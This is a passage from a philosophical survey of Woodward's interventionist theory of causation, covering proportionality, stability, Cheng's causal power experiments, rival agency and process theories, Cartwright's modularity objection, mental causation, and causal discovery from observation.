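Equally stable causes can give very different amounts of control. A radio's power switch determines whether there is any sound, while the tuning dial determines which of many stations plays. Woodward calls a cause *specific* to the extent that it has many possible values and each produces a different value of the effect. A gene's DNA sequence is a highly specific cause of the RNA that a cell copies from it, because changing the sequence changes the RNA correspondingly. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, explores whether the idea can clarify a distinction that biologists draw in the study of development. A protein whose mere presence triggers the growth of a whole body part is a "permissive" cause, more like the switch than the dial. ("Specific" can also mean that a cause has few other effects.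 Smoking is unspecific in this sense, since it causes many diseases.)

*Proportionality* concerns how much detail to put into the description of a cause. In the standard example, from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at no others sees a scarlet target and pecks. Woodward thinks it is better to say that the target's being red caused the peck than that its being scarlet did, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. A proportional description includes the differences in the cause that matter to the effect and leaves out those that don't. If this is right, it could explain why a psychologist's account of someone's behaviour is sometimes better than a neuron-by-neuron account.

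### Franklin-Hall's objection

In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that proportionality cannot show why "red" is a better choice than "scarlet". Comparing the two terms leaves out the other values each variable can take. If the alternative to scarlet is "any other colour", the scarlet claim wrongly implies that the pigeon would ignore crimson. But suppose the variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. Changing the target from scarlet to cyan stops the pecking, and changing it back restarts it, so each value of the cause matches one value of the effect. By Woodward's stated definition, this variable is as proportional as one with the values "red" and "not red". Woodward allows anything with at least two values to be a variable, so a fine-grained pair like this is always available.

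An obvious repair is to require that the variable's values cover every way the effect could come about. Scarlet-or-cyan fails this test because it leaves out crimson and green. Red-or-not-red fails too, because the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum with a current. The variable that passes has "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" as one value and "none of these" as the other. By the same reasoning, an ecologist shouldn't explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes, because floods, hunters or rabbit influenza could have had the same result.

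Stability seems to count against the long list, which works only if many background conditions hold, such as good light for the red target and moving air for the smell of food. Franklin-Hall replies that we can write these conditions into the variable, which then has the value "red target in good light, or food in moving air, or ...". No change in the background can then disrupt the relationship, so the explanation is perfectly stable as well as proportional and complete. But we learn little more from it than that the pigeon was in a situation in which it would peck.

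All these variables pass Woodward's test, so the objection does not affect his definition of a cause. But it does show that proportionality and stability alone cannot pick out the best level of explanation. Something must also restrict the choice of variables. Franklin-Hall considers requiring them to stand for *natural* properties, which Lewis understands as properties that mark real divisions in the world. She is wary of this because philosophers would probably just take their list of natural properties from the sciences, and because Woodward wants to avoid such metaphysical commitments. She also considers a proposal by the philosopher John Campbell, who prefers variables that people can already manipulate. For example, we can change what people do much more easily by talking to them than by adjusting their neurons. Campbell's proposal is closer to the spirit of interventionism, but it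 makes good explanations depend on current human abilities, which was also the problem with Collingwood's account of causes.

A better reply appeals to the purpose of explanations. According to Fischer, Woodward defends proportionality because it is useful for the goals of causal thinking. A person who wants the pigeon to peck can't act on the long list without choosing an item from it, and the items differ in their other effects. For example, food makes the pigeon less hungry, but tickling doesn't. The list therefore has a single effect on pecking but not on hunger, much as "obesity" has no single effect on lifespan until someone specifies how weight is to be changed. This is a reason to separate red targets from food that doesn't simply defer to scientists' habits, but it is a judgement about usefulness and can't be derived from a formula.

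### When two effects are the same

Even after we have fixed the variables, whether a relationship has held up can depend on how we measure it. Suppose a cause raises the probability of an outcome from 0 to 0.5 in one group and from 0.6 to 0.8 in another. The difference falls from 0.5 to 0.2, so the cause seems to be weaker in the second group. Patricia Cheng's measure, *causal power*, gives another answer. Writing e for the effect and c for the cause, it is:

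(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (1 − P(e|not c))

This is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 in the first group and 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 in the second. If the second group has 100 people, 60 would have the outcome anyway, so the cause can make a visible difference only to the other 40. If it is strong enough to produce the outcome in half of all people, it adds 20 cases, for a total of 80. It also acts on 30 of the first 60, but this doesn't show because they already have the outcome.

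In general, if background causes produce the outcome with probability b and the new cause independently produces it with probability q, the outcome has probability b + q − bq. Solving for q gives Cheng's formula. The derivation assumes that the background causes never prevent the outcome and are equally common whether or not the new cause is present. (A similar formula covers causes that prevent an outcome.)

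Liljeholm and Cheng (2007), in *When Is a Cause the "Same"?*, argue that the simple difference can't measure a strength that people carry from one setting to another. A cause that adds 0.5 in the first group would have to raise the probability to an impossible 1.1 in the second. Someone who used the difference would therefore have to conclude, before running any experiment in the second group, that the cause interacts with the background. Where the difference *can* stay constant, the cause must produce its extra cases only among people who would not otherwise have had the outcome, so it would be responding to the background causes rather than acting independently of them.

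They also tested which measure people use. In their first experiment, 50 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw results from two imaginary studies of whether allergy medicines cause headaches. Patients received medicine A in one study and medicines A and B together in the other. The students saw each patient before treatment, predicted whether the patient would have a headache afterwards and then saw the result. At the end, they judged whether medicine B causes headaches.

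Half of the students saw data in which headaches rose from 16 to 22 of 24 patients with A alone and from 0 to 18 of 24 with both medicines. The difference tripled, from 0.25 to 0.75, but causal power was 0.75 in both studies. The other students saw data in which treatment added six headaches in both studies, so the difference was constant but causal power changed. If people reason with causal power, the students in the first group should conclude that B is harmless. Eighteen of 25 did, compared with 5 of 25 in the second group.

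The second experiment used 30 students and three studies of a single medicine. These are the results that half of them saw:

| Headaches without the medicine | Headaches with it | Difference | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 24 | 20 of 24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The other half saw no headaches without the medicine and 6, 12 and 18 with it. The differences were the same as in the table, but causal power also varied. The students were asked whether the medicine interacted with some factor that varied across the studies. 5 of 15 said yes when causal power was constant, and 13 of 15 said yes when it varied. If they had relied on the difference, both groups would have answered alike.

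The samples were small, and the before-and-after display allowed a shortcut. A student could ignore every patient who already had a headache and note how many of the rest developed one, which gives causal power without any grasp of the theory. Liljeholm and Cheng report the same pattern in versions with separate treated and untreated groups, where the shortcut is harder. Barberia, Baetu and colleagues (2014) nevertheless challenged the conclusion in *When is a cause the "same"? Incoherent generalization across contexts*. The evidence better supports the claim that people *can* judge sameness by causal power than the claim that they always do.

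### Do people prefer stable causes?

A cause can have the same average strength in two populations and be much more stable in one of them. *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo, 2018) tested whether stability affects people's judgements. In the first experiment, 182 online participants played a scientist on a fictional planet, studying whether lizard-like "zelmos" get sore antennas from eating yona plants. Eating the plants raised the rate of soreness by about 0.4 overall. Participants then saw the results separately for zelmos that drank salty water and those that drank fresh water. In the stable version, the increase was about the same in both groups (0.36 and 0.38, for example). In the unstable version, it was about 0.83 with salty water and 0.01 with fresh.

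Participants agreed much less with the statement that eating yonas causes sore antennas when the relationship was unstable, even though its average strength was the same. But an unstable relationship also holds for fewer animals, which could have explained the result. The second experiment, with 393 participants, therefore set the share of the population in the favourable condition at 30%, 50% or 70%. Ratings were again lower for unstable relationships, and the share had no reliable effect.

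The third experiment used a realistic report in which folate supplements doubled average bone density. In the stable version, they doubled it for people with either of two equally common variants of a gene. In the unstable version, only people with variant A benefited. The 201 participants didn't know which variant they had. Those who read the stable version agreed more that folate increases bone density, by about half a standard deviation, and were more willing to consider taking it. They were not significantly more interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial. (The researchers had excluded another 119 people who failed a memory check.)

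Vasilyeva and colleagues conclude that people consider stable relationships better guides to action even when the expected benefit is the same. But the options they matched on expected bone density may still have differed in expected benefit. If density doubles on average but doesn't change for variant B, it must triple for variant A. Someone who cares more about avoiding fragile bones than about having very dense ones should prefer a certain doubling to an even chance of tripling or no change. The choice may therefore reflect ordinary caution about risk.

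*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two virtues that the word "stability" covers. A generalisation has *breadth* if it holds in many circumstances, and it gives *guidance* if it helps people tell where it will hold. Adding "in zelmos that drink salty water" to "Eating yonas causes sore antennas" doesn't make the unstable relationship hold for any more zelmos, but it helps a zelmo-keeper know which ones to worry about.

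### Norms from goals

These experiments show how people reason but don't establish whether they reason well. Woodward's functional approach connects the two questions with an argument in two parts. The empirical part is that people's causal reasoning regularly has some feature, and the normative part is that this feature helps them achieve something they want. One such feature is the preference for stable causes. Suppose a doctor moves from the folate study to a town where only one person in ten has variant A. The supplement that triples density for variant A alone would raise the town's average by 20%, while the one that works for everybody would still double it. A doctor who doesn't know the mix of variants in the next town has good reason to prefer the stable relationship.

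Manola and Psillos worry that, because Woodward draws norms such as invariance and proportionality from studies of how people think, the norms might depend entirely on what people happen to do and so could not be used to criticise it. They believe that the appeal to goals solves this problem, and the example of causal power supports them. Causal power is the right measure for independent causes because it predicts correctly in new settings. That would be true even if most of the students had judged by the difference, since adding 0.5 to 0.6 would still have given 1.1, an impossible probability.

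Andersen (2022), in *Review of James Woodward's Causation with a Human Face*, regrets that the book doesn't examine what systematically misleads people, as when they infer that one event caused another merely because it came first. However common that inference is, people have reason to reject it, because acting on it often fails to achieve their goals.

Norms can also guide research on how people reason. Woodward (2020), in *Teoría normativa y Psicología descriptiva en la comprensión del razonamiento causal*, compares this with research on vision, where scientists measure actual sight against an ideal observer's.

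Fischer raises a harder case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. Nearly everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. But someone who wanted to save the bottle would have had to stop both of them, so the distinction seems useless for control. Fischer suggests that causal reasoning has several uses, and that here it serves to assign responsibility. Woodward also mentions this purpose for claims about particular events. The answer is plausible, but there must be limits on which goals it can appeal to. If a defender could invent a new goal whenever people's judgements failed to serve the old ones, the approach could never be used to criticize anyone's causal reasoning. Responsibility is an acceptable goal because people have reasons to care about it that don't depend on this example.

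### Cheng's proposal for statistics and AI

In *Humans' Invariance Assumption*, a guest commentary on The Brains Blog, Cheng says that people assume by default that a cause works the same way in a new setting, and treat a clear failure of this assumption as a signal to revise their ideas. She proposes that researchers in statistics and AI consider the same approach. She mainly criticises logistic regression, the usual method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes such as whether a tumour is malignant. In its simplest form, it assumes that a cause multiplies the *odds* of an outcome (the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by a constant factor.

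The choice of assumption can matter a great deal. Take the study in which headaches rose from 16 to 22 of 24 patients, and suppose a doctor wants to predict the medicine's effect at a clinic where only 5% of patients would otherwise have headaches:

| What stays the same | Value in the first study | Predicted headaches at the new clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.25 | 30% |
| Factor by which the odds rise | 5.5 | 22% |
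| Causal power | 0.75 | 76% |

If the medicine acts independently of other causes of headache, 76% is correct. Woodward agrees with Cheng about this in his reply to her. Statisticians usually say that two causes interact if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Woodward thinks this is sensible for continuous quantities, such as the stretch of a spring, but wrong for yes-or-no outcomes, where independent causes overlap. He extends the argument to machine learning, on the controversial premise that many current algorithms learn only correlations. Some researchers have designed training methods that look for invariant relationships.

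The proposal is strongest as advice about where to start. Medicines often interact with a patient's genes or diet, and a model that always assumed independence would then make confident mistakes. Cheng answers that failed predictions show when the assumption is wrong. If the doctor gives the medicine to patients at the new clinic and 40% get headaches, the prediction of 76% was wrong. There is then probably an interacting factor to find, or a better description of the cause, as there was when newtons replaced kilograms on the moon, but the failed prediction doesn't show which.

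## Rival accounts of causation and their objections

Like earlier theories, Woodward's account links causation to manipulation, but it doesn't depend on human agency or try to define causation in non-causal terms. Some critics want to bring human agency back into the account, while others still want a non-causal definition. Others hold that causation is a physical connection, or that no single test covers every cause. The most technical objection concerns decisions and other mental states, which nobody can change without also changing a brain.

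### Causes as means for a free agent

Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to colour. On a common view, an object is red if it would look red to normal observers in normal light, so an account of redness has to mention observers. Philosophers call such properties *secondary qualities*. Menzies and Price thought causation was also a secondary quality, but that an account of it has to mention agents who act rather than observers who see.

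Menzies and Price use the comparison between causation and colour to answer several objections. A theory of colour that mentions observers doesn't imply that sunsets were colourless before eyes evolved, because we describe those sunsets by the standards we have now. In the same way, there could be causes before there were agents. Children can learn the word "red" from samples, without a definition. Menzies and Price held that people similarly learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, and they hoped that this would keep their definition of causation from being circular.

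Woodward objected that the theory makes causation too subjective. Friction between continental plates would cause earthquakes whatever people could do or cared about, and he thought it "bizarre and magical" to suppose otherwise. He also asked why people would have evolved to separate causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations and people projected causation onto it.

Price (2014) replies in *Causation, Intervention and Agency* that many useful words depend on the speaker's situation. People on both sides of a border use "foreigner" with the same meaning but apply it to each other, yet foreigners are real and scientists can study where they live. "Here" and "now" also depend on the speaker, but they are not wasteful, since a traveller with a perfect map still needs to know which point on it is "here". Price thinks that "cause" depends in a similar way on being an agent.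 In his view, creatures that could only watch the world would have no use for the word. And if agents lived in a region where time's arrow pointed the other way, so that disorder grew towards what we call the past, they would disagree with us about which events were causes and which were effects.

He also uses a more ordinary example from Woodward. A patient dies for lack of antibiotics. A stranger in a distant city could have saved the patient by bringing some, but nobody holds the stranger causally responsible, because nobody treats such a visit as a serious possibility. Woodward accepts that people's interests affect what they treat as a serious possibility, and that this makes his own account slightly subjective.

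Price concedes that an agency theory has to allow for free actions that are not interventions, as placebo effects show, and that he and Menzies did not do this. He thinks such a theory can, because judgements of colour need the same kind of correction. A salesman in a tie shop learns not to trust how a tie looks under unusual lighting, and an agent can likewise learn when not to trust the results of an action. Woodward had suggested that people treat their own voluntary actions as interventions by default. Someone who flips a switch in an unfamiliar house and sees a lamp go on and off will conclude that the switch controls the lamp, and will usually be right.

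Price also answers Woodward's objection that he and Menzies could extend their agency theory to earthquakes only through a resemblance that is itself causal. Woodward also believes in causes that nobody can reach, such as those inside the sun, so he needs some basis for saying what would happen there under an intervention. Price argues that the agency theory can use the same basis, whatever it is. Suppose that we could reach some distant region only through two wormholes, and that clocks sent through one came out running in the opposite direction to clocks sent through the other. Which events we could use to bring about which others in that region would then depend on our route, and Price doubts that there would be any further fact about which events were the causes.

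These replies bring the two views close together, and Price calls Woodward's work a "magisterial vindication" of the agency approach. They also change the approach, which Price now presents as an explanation of why creatures like us have causal concepts rather than an account of what causation is. In that form it hardly competes with Woodward's definitions. Price and Woodward still disagree about whether the direction of causation depends on the agent. Price's reversed agents don't settle this, because their region differs physically from ours and they might be detecting that difference. The direction would then depend on the region rather than the agents. The same answer works for the wormholes if the distant region has its own arrow of time.

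### What makes causal claims true?

For Woodward, to say that a drug causes recovery is to say that more patients would recover if doctors intervened to give it to them. Many philosophers think that a claim about what *would* happen needs a *truthmaker*, something about how the world actually is that makes the claim true, such as the drug's chemistry and the laws of nature. It seems very plausible that two worlds with exactly the same particles and laws couldn't differ in whether the drug works. In a 2005 review of *Making Things Happen*, Eric Hiddleston concluded that we can explain causation directly through the laws, without mentioning interventions.

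Hall's recipe of changing one small region of the world and letting the laws run forward is one attempt to supply such a ground. The philosopher David Papineau looks for it in correlations. If anxiety and weight are uncorrelated but both are correlated with blood pressure, this pattern suggests that each of them affects blood pressure and neither affects the other. Papineau hopes to reduce causal relations to patterns of this sort. (Michael Strevens, another critic, attacked Woodward on different grounds. As Baumgartner reports, he argued that Woodward's notion of a cause without qualification makes the definitions viciously circular.)

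In his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward accepts that there will be a deeper scientific explanation of why the drug works, probably in terms of biochemistry. It doesn't follow that someone could state this explanation without any claims about what would happen in other circumstances, and it is far from obvious that they could. Hooke's law, for example, implies how far a spring would stretch under loads that nobody has hung from it. If laws and mechanisms always have this kind of content, they can't provide the ground that Hiddleston wanted. Woodward thinks the question is still open.

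In a later paper, *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward ask instead which features of the world allow causal reasoning to succeed. They compare causal reasoning to sight. People judge shapes from shading partly by assuming that light comes from above, and this works because the sun is overhead. Causal reasoning also relies on facts about our surroundings, which they call its "infrastructure".

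Many variables are independent of each other. The result of a coin toss, for example, is unrelated to the temperature or to stock prices. If everything were correlated with everything else, nobody could run a randomised trial, because any method of assigning patients to groups would be correlated with their health.

Interventions are also often possible. We can imagine a world where they are never possible, because a hidden common cause always determines both the experimenter's choice and the result. Experiments in that world would look just like ours but would mislead everyone who ran them.

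Large-scale behaviour usually doesn't depend on small-scale detail. Engineers can predict what a bulldozer will do without knowing the state of its quarks. If those details mattered, a tiny error about them would ruin the prediction, and a useful science of bulldozers would be impossible.

Physics explains some of this. Gravity and electromagnetic forces weaken with distance, and the forces inside atomic nuclei weaken much faster. Everyday objects are also electrically neutral, and the earth's gravity is much stronger than the pull of anything nearby, so most objects have almost no effect on each other unless they are close together. Two gas molecules have correlated motions just after they collide, but the correlation soon disappears as each hits other molecules. The scale of description also matters. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may depend very slightly, through gravity,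 on where its owner is sitting, but the cup's position on the desk doesn't.

Weinberger and colleagues don't claim that causation *consists* of these features, so they don't offer a truthmaker. They expect causal ideas to fail where the features are missing, even if the laws of nature still hold. General relativity may be an example. Its equations link matter to the geometry of spacetime, but physicists can't fully describe the matter without referring to the geometry, so it is hard to say what it would mean to intervene on one with respect to the other. Systems in which disorder decreases with time also seem hard to describe causally, although they obey the same laws as ordinary ones. This supports the reply to Price, since it suggests that the direction of causation depends on physical conditions.

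They add that causal claims of Woodward's kind are unlikely to be overturned because they commit us to very little. "Aspirin relieves headaches" is a claim about what happens when people take aspirin, so discoveries about how aspirin works are unlikely to refute it. There are exceptions. Before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, physicists who experimented with cathode rays could not have known that they needed to control for X-rays. But most mistakes come to light without a deeper theory, through better experiments on the same variables, as when psychologists fail to replicate a result.

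This explains well how people can know about causes without knowing what grounds them, but Hiddleston could fairly say that it answers another question. The list of features includes the possibility of interventions, which is itself a causal notion. A successful reduction along Papineau's lines would give Hiddleston what he asked for. It would have to derive the right causal claims, including those about hidden common causes, from facts about correlation alone, and Weinberger and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this.

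### Causation as a physical connection

Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe developed theories in which causation is a physical process. In a simple version, one event causes another only if a continuous process through space and time connects them and carries a conserved quantity (one whose total never changes), such as energy or momentum. When one billiard ball strikes another, momentum passes between them. This account explains causation without counterfactuals and ties it to quantities that physicists can measure.

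The process theory works best for particular events. When Suzy's rock reaches the bottle before Billy's, it takes an interventionist some work to explain why her throw was the cause, while a process theorist only has to point to the momentum her rock passed to the glass.

The theory does much worse with *omissions*, since it can't count the gardener's failure to water the plant as a cause of its death. Process theorists can accept this and say that the gardener is to blame because watering would have saved the plant, but that calling the failure a "cause" is speaking loosely.

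Cases of *double prevention*, in which a cause acts by removing something that was preventing the effect, are harder to dismiss. In a mousetrap, a catch holds down a bar against the pull of a spring. When a mouse nudges the catch, the catch slips and the bar snaps shut. All the energy of the snap comes from the spring rather than the mouse, so the simple process theory implies that the nudge didn't cause the trap to close. An interventionist would say it did, because the trap would have stayed open if something had stopped the nudge.

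Living things use double prevention too. Some gut bacteria make the enzymes that digest the sugar lactose only when lactose is present. Normally, a protein sits on the bacteria's DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose enters the cell, a product of it binds to the protein, the protein comes off the DNA, and the cell starts making the enzymes. Biologists say that lactose switches the genes on. Ruling out this causal claim is a serious drawback for a theory, and calling the relationship something other than causation would not make it any less useful to biologists.

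The simple process theory also makes causation depend on physics in an odd way. In one version of Newton's theory, gravity acts at a distance, with no process connecting the moon to the sea. If that version were true, the process theory would imply that the moon does not cause the tides, even though moving the moon would still change them.

If a transfer of energy were enough for causation, the theory would also count too many things as causes. Someone who shouts at Suzy's rock in flight gives it a little energy, some of which reaches the bottle, but the shout makes no difference to whether the bottle breaks. To exclude the shout, a process theorist needs some idea of what makes a difference, and Woodward's account begins with that idea.

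Physical processes still matter because they explain *how* a cause acts. Someone who knows how the mousetrap works can change the spring to make it snap harder or the catch to make it go off more easily, but experiments that vary the two parts separately would reveal this too. The process theory still handles the case of Suzy and Billy better. Interventionists have had to add to their definitions to deal with such cases, and they still don't handle all of them.

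### Cartwright on modularity and on single tests

Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects to modularity, the assumption that someone could change any one mechanism in a system without changing the others. She argues that this assumption is often false, and that engineers may deliberately violate it in well-designed machines.

Her example is a carburettor, the device that mixed fuel with air in older cars. The shape of its chamber helps to determine several causal relationships at once, which saves space and material. Here is a much simplified version with invented equations, in which *s* is a number that depends on the chamber's shape:

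- Fuel in the chamber = s × output of the fuel pump
- Air in the chamber = 2s × opening of the air valve

An engineer who wants each unit of pumping to deliver more fuel can reshape the chamber to raise s from 3 to 4. But this also raises the effect of the air valve from 6 to 8. If only the shape can be altered, nobody can change the first relationship without changing the second.

An interventionist can reply that no one has to reshape the chamber to intervene on the *amount* of fuel. Someone could disconnect the pump and inject a measured dose, which overrides the first equation and leaves the second alone. The example therefore doesn't rule out interventions on the fuel, but it does show that a model in which interventions work can still mislead someone who wants to redesign the machine, because the equations don't show that they depend on the same part.

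A network that reorganises itself is a more serious case. Weinberger and colleagues discuss a hypothetical example from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, in which disabling one gene changes causal relationships throughout the network. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trait has the value 2A + B, where A and B are each 1 if that gene is active and 0 if it isn't. With both genes active, the trait is 3. A modular model predicts that disabling A will lower it to 1. Instead, the network reorganises so that the trait equals 5B, which raises it to 5.

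| Gene A | Gene B | Modular prediction | Reorganising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 3 | 3 |
| Disabled | Active | 1 | 5 |

A still counts as a total cause of the trait, because intervening on A changes the trait. But a biologist could not build up a picture from separate experiments. One who had learned from earlier tests that B adds 1 would be wrong about B once A was gone.

Weinberger and colleagues reply that modularity comes in degrees and that many real gene networks have enough of it for biologists to study them part by part. Two springs joined together, for example, are modular to the extent that someone can heat one and change its stiffness without affecting the other. If a system's modularity failed badly enough, they think it would be unclear whether it had a single causal structure at all. This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal to Cartwright, because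 it means researchers have to check each system for modularity and can't rely on a causal model to guarantee it. Biologists and engineers can find out how often modularity fails by altering several parts of a system together and comparing the results with predictions from altering them singly.

Cartwright also objects that Woodward confuses causation with one way of testing for it, and so withholds the word "cause" wherever the test can't be run. Woodward replies in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy survey that his account doesn't require anyone to carry out the intervention. It also allows people to support causal claims with data collected without intervening, though on his view those claims are still about what an intervention would do.

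The other complaint is that Woodward relies on a single criterion. Scientists use several when they look for causes, including contact in space and time, the transfer of energy, and usefulness for control, and Cartwright thinks that different criteria suit different causal claims. Woodward agrees that he uses only one, but replies that this is a fault only if another criterion conflicts with his in realistic cases and clearly gives the better answer. He says that Cartwright has no uncontroversial case of this kind. For claims about what kinds of thing cause what, he seems to be right, since the energy criterion gives the worse answer about lactose. Claims about particular events are less favourable to him. People see at once from the contact that the rock that struck the bottle is the cause, without fixing Billy's throw and varying Suzy's.

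### Can a decision move an arm?

Suppose a person decides to raise an arm, and the arm goes up. Many philosophers are non-reductive physicalists, who hold that the decision *supervenes* on the state of the person's brain, meaning that the decision can't change unless the brain state changes too. They also hold that the decision is not the same thing as the brain state, because different brain states could amount to the same decision. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim challenged this view with the *causal exclusion* argument: if every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, the brain state is enough to raise the arm, and the decision seems to contribute nothing.

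Interventionism seemed to solve this problem. In 2007 Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober proposed that experiments could show which effects a mental state has. If changing people's decisions changes how their arms move, then decisions cause movements.

Michael Baumgartner replied that Woodward's own definitions rule this out. His argument runs as follows:

1. The brain state causes the movement by a physical route that doesn't pass through the decision.
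2. An intervention on the decision with respect to the movement must therefore be independent of the brain state.
3. Nothing can change the decision without changing the brain state.
4. So no intervention on the decision with respect to the movement is possible, and the decision doesn't cause the movement.

Leaving the brain state out of the model doesn't help, because Woodward's conditions also cover causes outside the model.

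The result depends on how we read the definition of a direct cause, which refers to a possible intervention on X that changes Y "when" all other variables are fixed. In his paper on the logic of the definition, Baumgartner distinguishes four readings and tests them on the claims that every variable causes itself, that a mental state causes a later brain event, and that a mental state causes a later mental state. Nearly everyone rejects the first claim, and non-reductive physicalists accept the other two.

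| Reading of "X directly causes Y" | Self-causation | Mental state causes brain event | Mental state causes mental state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If* someone intervened on X with the rest fixed, Y would change | True | True | True |
| An intervention on X is possible, and *if* the rest were fixed, Y would change | False | False | True |
| An intervention on X is possible with the rest fixed, and Y changes | False | False | False |
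| As above, but the claim has no meaning if the intervention or the fixing is impossible | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless |

The first reading makes all three claims trivially true, because a conditional is true in standard logic whenever its "if" part is impossible. The third and fourth readings match Woodward's 2003 and 2008 verdicts on impossible interventions. None of the four readings rejects self-causation while accepting the other two claims, so people who use interventionism to defend mental causes have probably been switching between readings without noticing.

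Woodward (2011) argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the exclusion argument rests on a mistake about what a researcher should hold fixed. Under his amended definitions, an intervention on the decision may also change the brain state on which the decision supervenes, and a test of the decision's effects doesn't have to hold that brain state fixed. Researchers still have to control for everything else, including ordinary confounders. The decision causes the arm's movement if changing the decision in this way changes what the arm does.

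His argument for the change uses a cholesterol example that Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines introduced. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which protects against it. If someone has 150 units of the first and 50 of the second, it would be absurd to test the effect of the total by raising it from 200 to 220 while holding both parts fixed. Likewise, no one testing a drug in a medical trial tries to vary whether patients take it while holding its chemical ingredients fixed.

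Baumgartner accepts both examples but denies that they carry over to decisions. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, so the parts can't confound a test of the total. Medical researchers also assume that a drug works entirely through its chemistry. Non-reductive physicalists say that a decision is something more than a brain state, and some add that it has powers of its own. If so, the brain state might confound a test of the decision just as any other separate cause could. Non-reductive physicalists need an argument beyond these examples to show that it doesn't.

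He also shows that the amended definition can't provide the evidence that Shapiro and Sober wanted. Suppose that in one causal graph, the decision and the brain state both have arrows to the next brain event, a signal to the region that controls movement. In a second graph, only the brain state has an arrow to the signal, and the decision is a by-product with no effect on it. The graphs would give different results only if someone changed the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which is impossible, so every experiment that anyone could run fits both. The amended definition still always favours the first graph, so the verdict that the decision is a cause comes from the definition and not from the data.

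Woodward answers that the two graphs describe the same situation, because by interventionist standards there is no causal difference between them if no possible intervention separates them. Baumgartner replies that the choice of graph then becomes a matter of convention, and that one could just as well draw as few arrows as possible, which would leave the decision with no effects. Even under Woodward's convention, the decision gets its own arrow only to the first event outside its physical basis. After that, its influence follows the same path as the brain state's.

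Baumgartner is right that interventionism can't refute someone who thinks that decisions are by-products that cause nothing. No experiment could, so only an argument about what decisions are could settle the question. The amended definition is still better for research, because under the original, psychologists couldn't have called anything mental a cause of behaviour, however reliably they could change behaviour by changing people's minds.

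Raising total cholesterol from 200 to 220 makes heart disease more likely if the extra 20 units are low-density cholesterol and less likely if they are high-density, so total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. A decision could have the same problem if its effects depended on which brain state underlay it. Psychologists can test this by leading people to the same decision in different ways, through an argument, a reward or a habit, and seeing whether they then act alike.

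## Learning causes by experiment and by observation

Psychologists can test some claims about decisions by experiment, but nobody can run an experiment for every causal question. Some experiments would be unethical, and others would cost too much or take too long. We therefore need to know what an agent can learn from observation alone, and which experiments would let it learn the rest.

### Three models for one set of records

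Causal models are *observationally equivalent* if they imply the same correlations. Woodward's algebraic example, described earlier, compares two such models:

- Y causes Z: Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V
- Hidden common cause: Y = 2X + U and Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V

A researcher who is sure that no unmeasured factor affects both Y and Z can reject the second model, in which U affects both. But this doesn't establish that Y causes Z. Suppose U and V are independent of X and of each other, vary equally and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The arrow between Y and Z can then point the other way:

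- Z causes Y: Z = 7X + W and Y = −0.1X + 0.3Z + R, where R = 0.1U − 0.3V

W and R are independent here, so this model needs no hidden common cause, and it fits the records exactly as well as the others.

| Model | X raised by 1 | Y raised by 1 | Z raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y causes Z | Y rises by 2, Z by 7 | Z rises by 3 | Y unchanged |
| Hidden common cause | Y rises by 2, Z by 7 | Z unchanged | Y unchanged |
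| Z causes Y | Y rises by 2, Z by 7 | Z unchanged | Y rises by 0.3 |

An experiment on X would be wasted, because all three models predict the same result. Only interventions on Y and Z can separate them.

### What observation can settle

Observation does better in other cases, given some assumptions. The main one is the *causal Markov condition*. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give us further information about it. Once we know that the air pressure is low, for example, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whatever the barometer reads. The condition applies only to graphs that include every common cause of their variables. If a graph leaves out the pressure, the barometer reading and the storm are correlated, but no arrow in the graph explains the correlation.

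The condition alone is of limited use, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables is compatible with any correlations. Researchers therefore usually add a second assumption, *faithfulness*, which holds that when two variables are independent, the reason is the shape of the graph and not effects that happen to cancel out. Under this assumption, researchers favour graphs with fewer arrows.

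Together, these assumptions sometimes reveal the direction of causation. In the gas grill described earlier, suppose someone sets the gas and the igniter independently. The two are uncorrelated, but each is correlated with the flame. If the flame caused either of them, or passed on the influence of one to the other, they would be correlated too. So the arrows must run from the gas and the igniter to the flame. Statisticians call a variable in the flame's position a *collider*. Another sign of a collider is that its causes become correlated once we know its value. If there is no flame but the gas is on, the igniter must be off.

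Suppose instead that A and C are correlated but become independent once we know B. Three graphs fit this pattern: A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C. In *N − 1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables* (2004), the philosophers Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines sorted all 25 loop-free graphs on three variables into 11 groups, such that observation cannot distinguish between graphs in the same group. Only four graphs have a group to themselves: the one with no arrows and the three in which two unconnected variables cause the third. If every pair of variables is directly connected, six graphs fit the data, and observation cannot settle the direction of any arrow.

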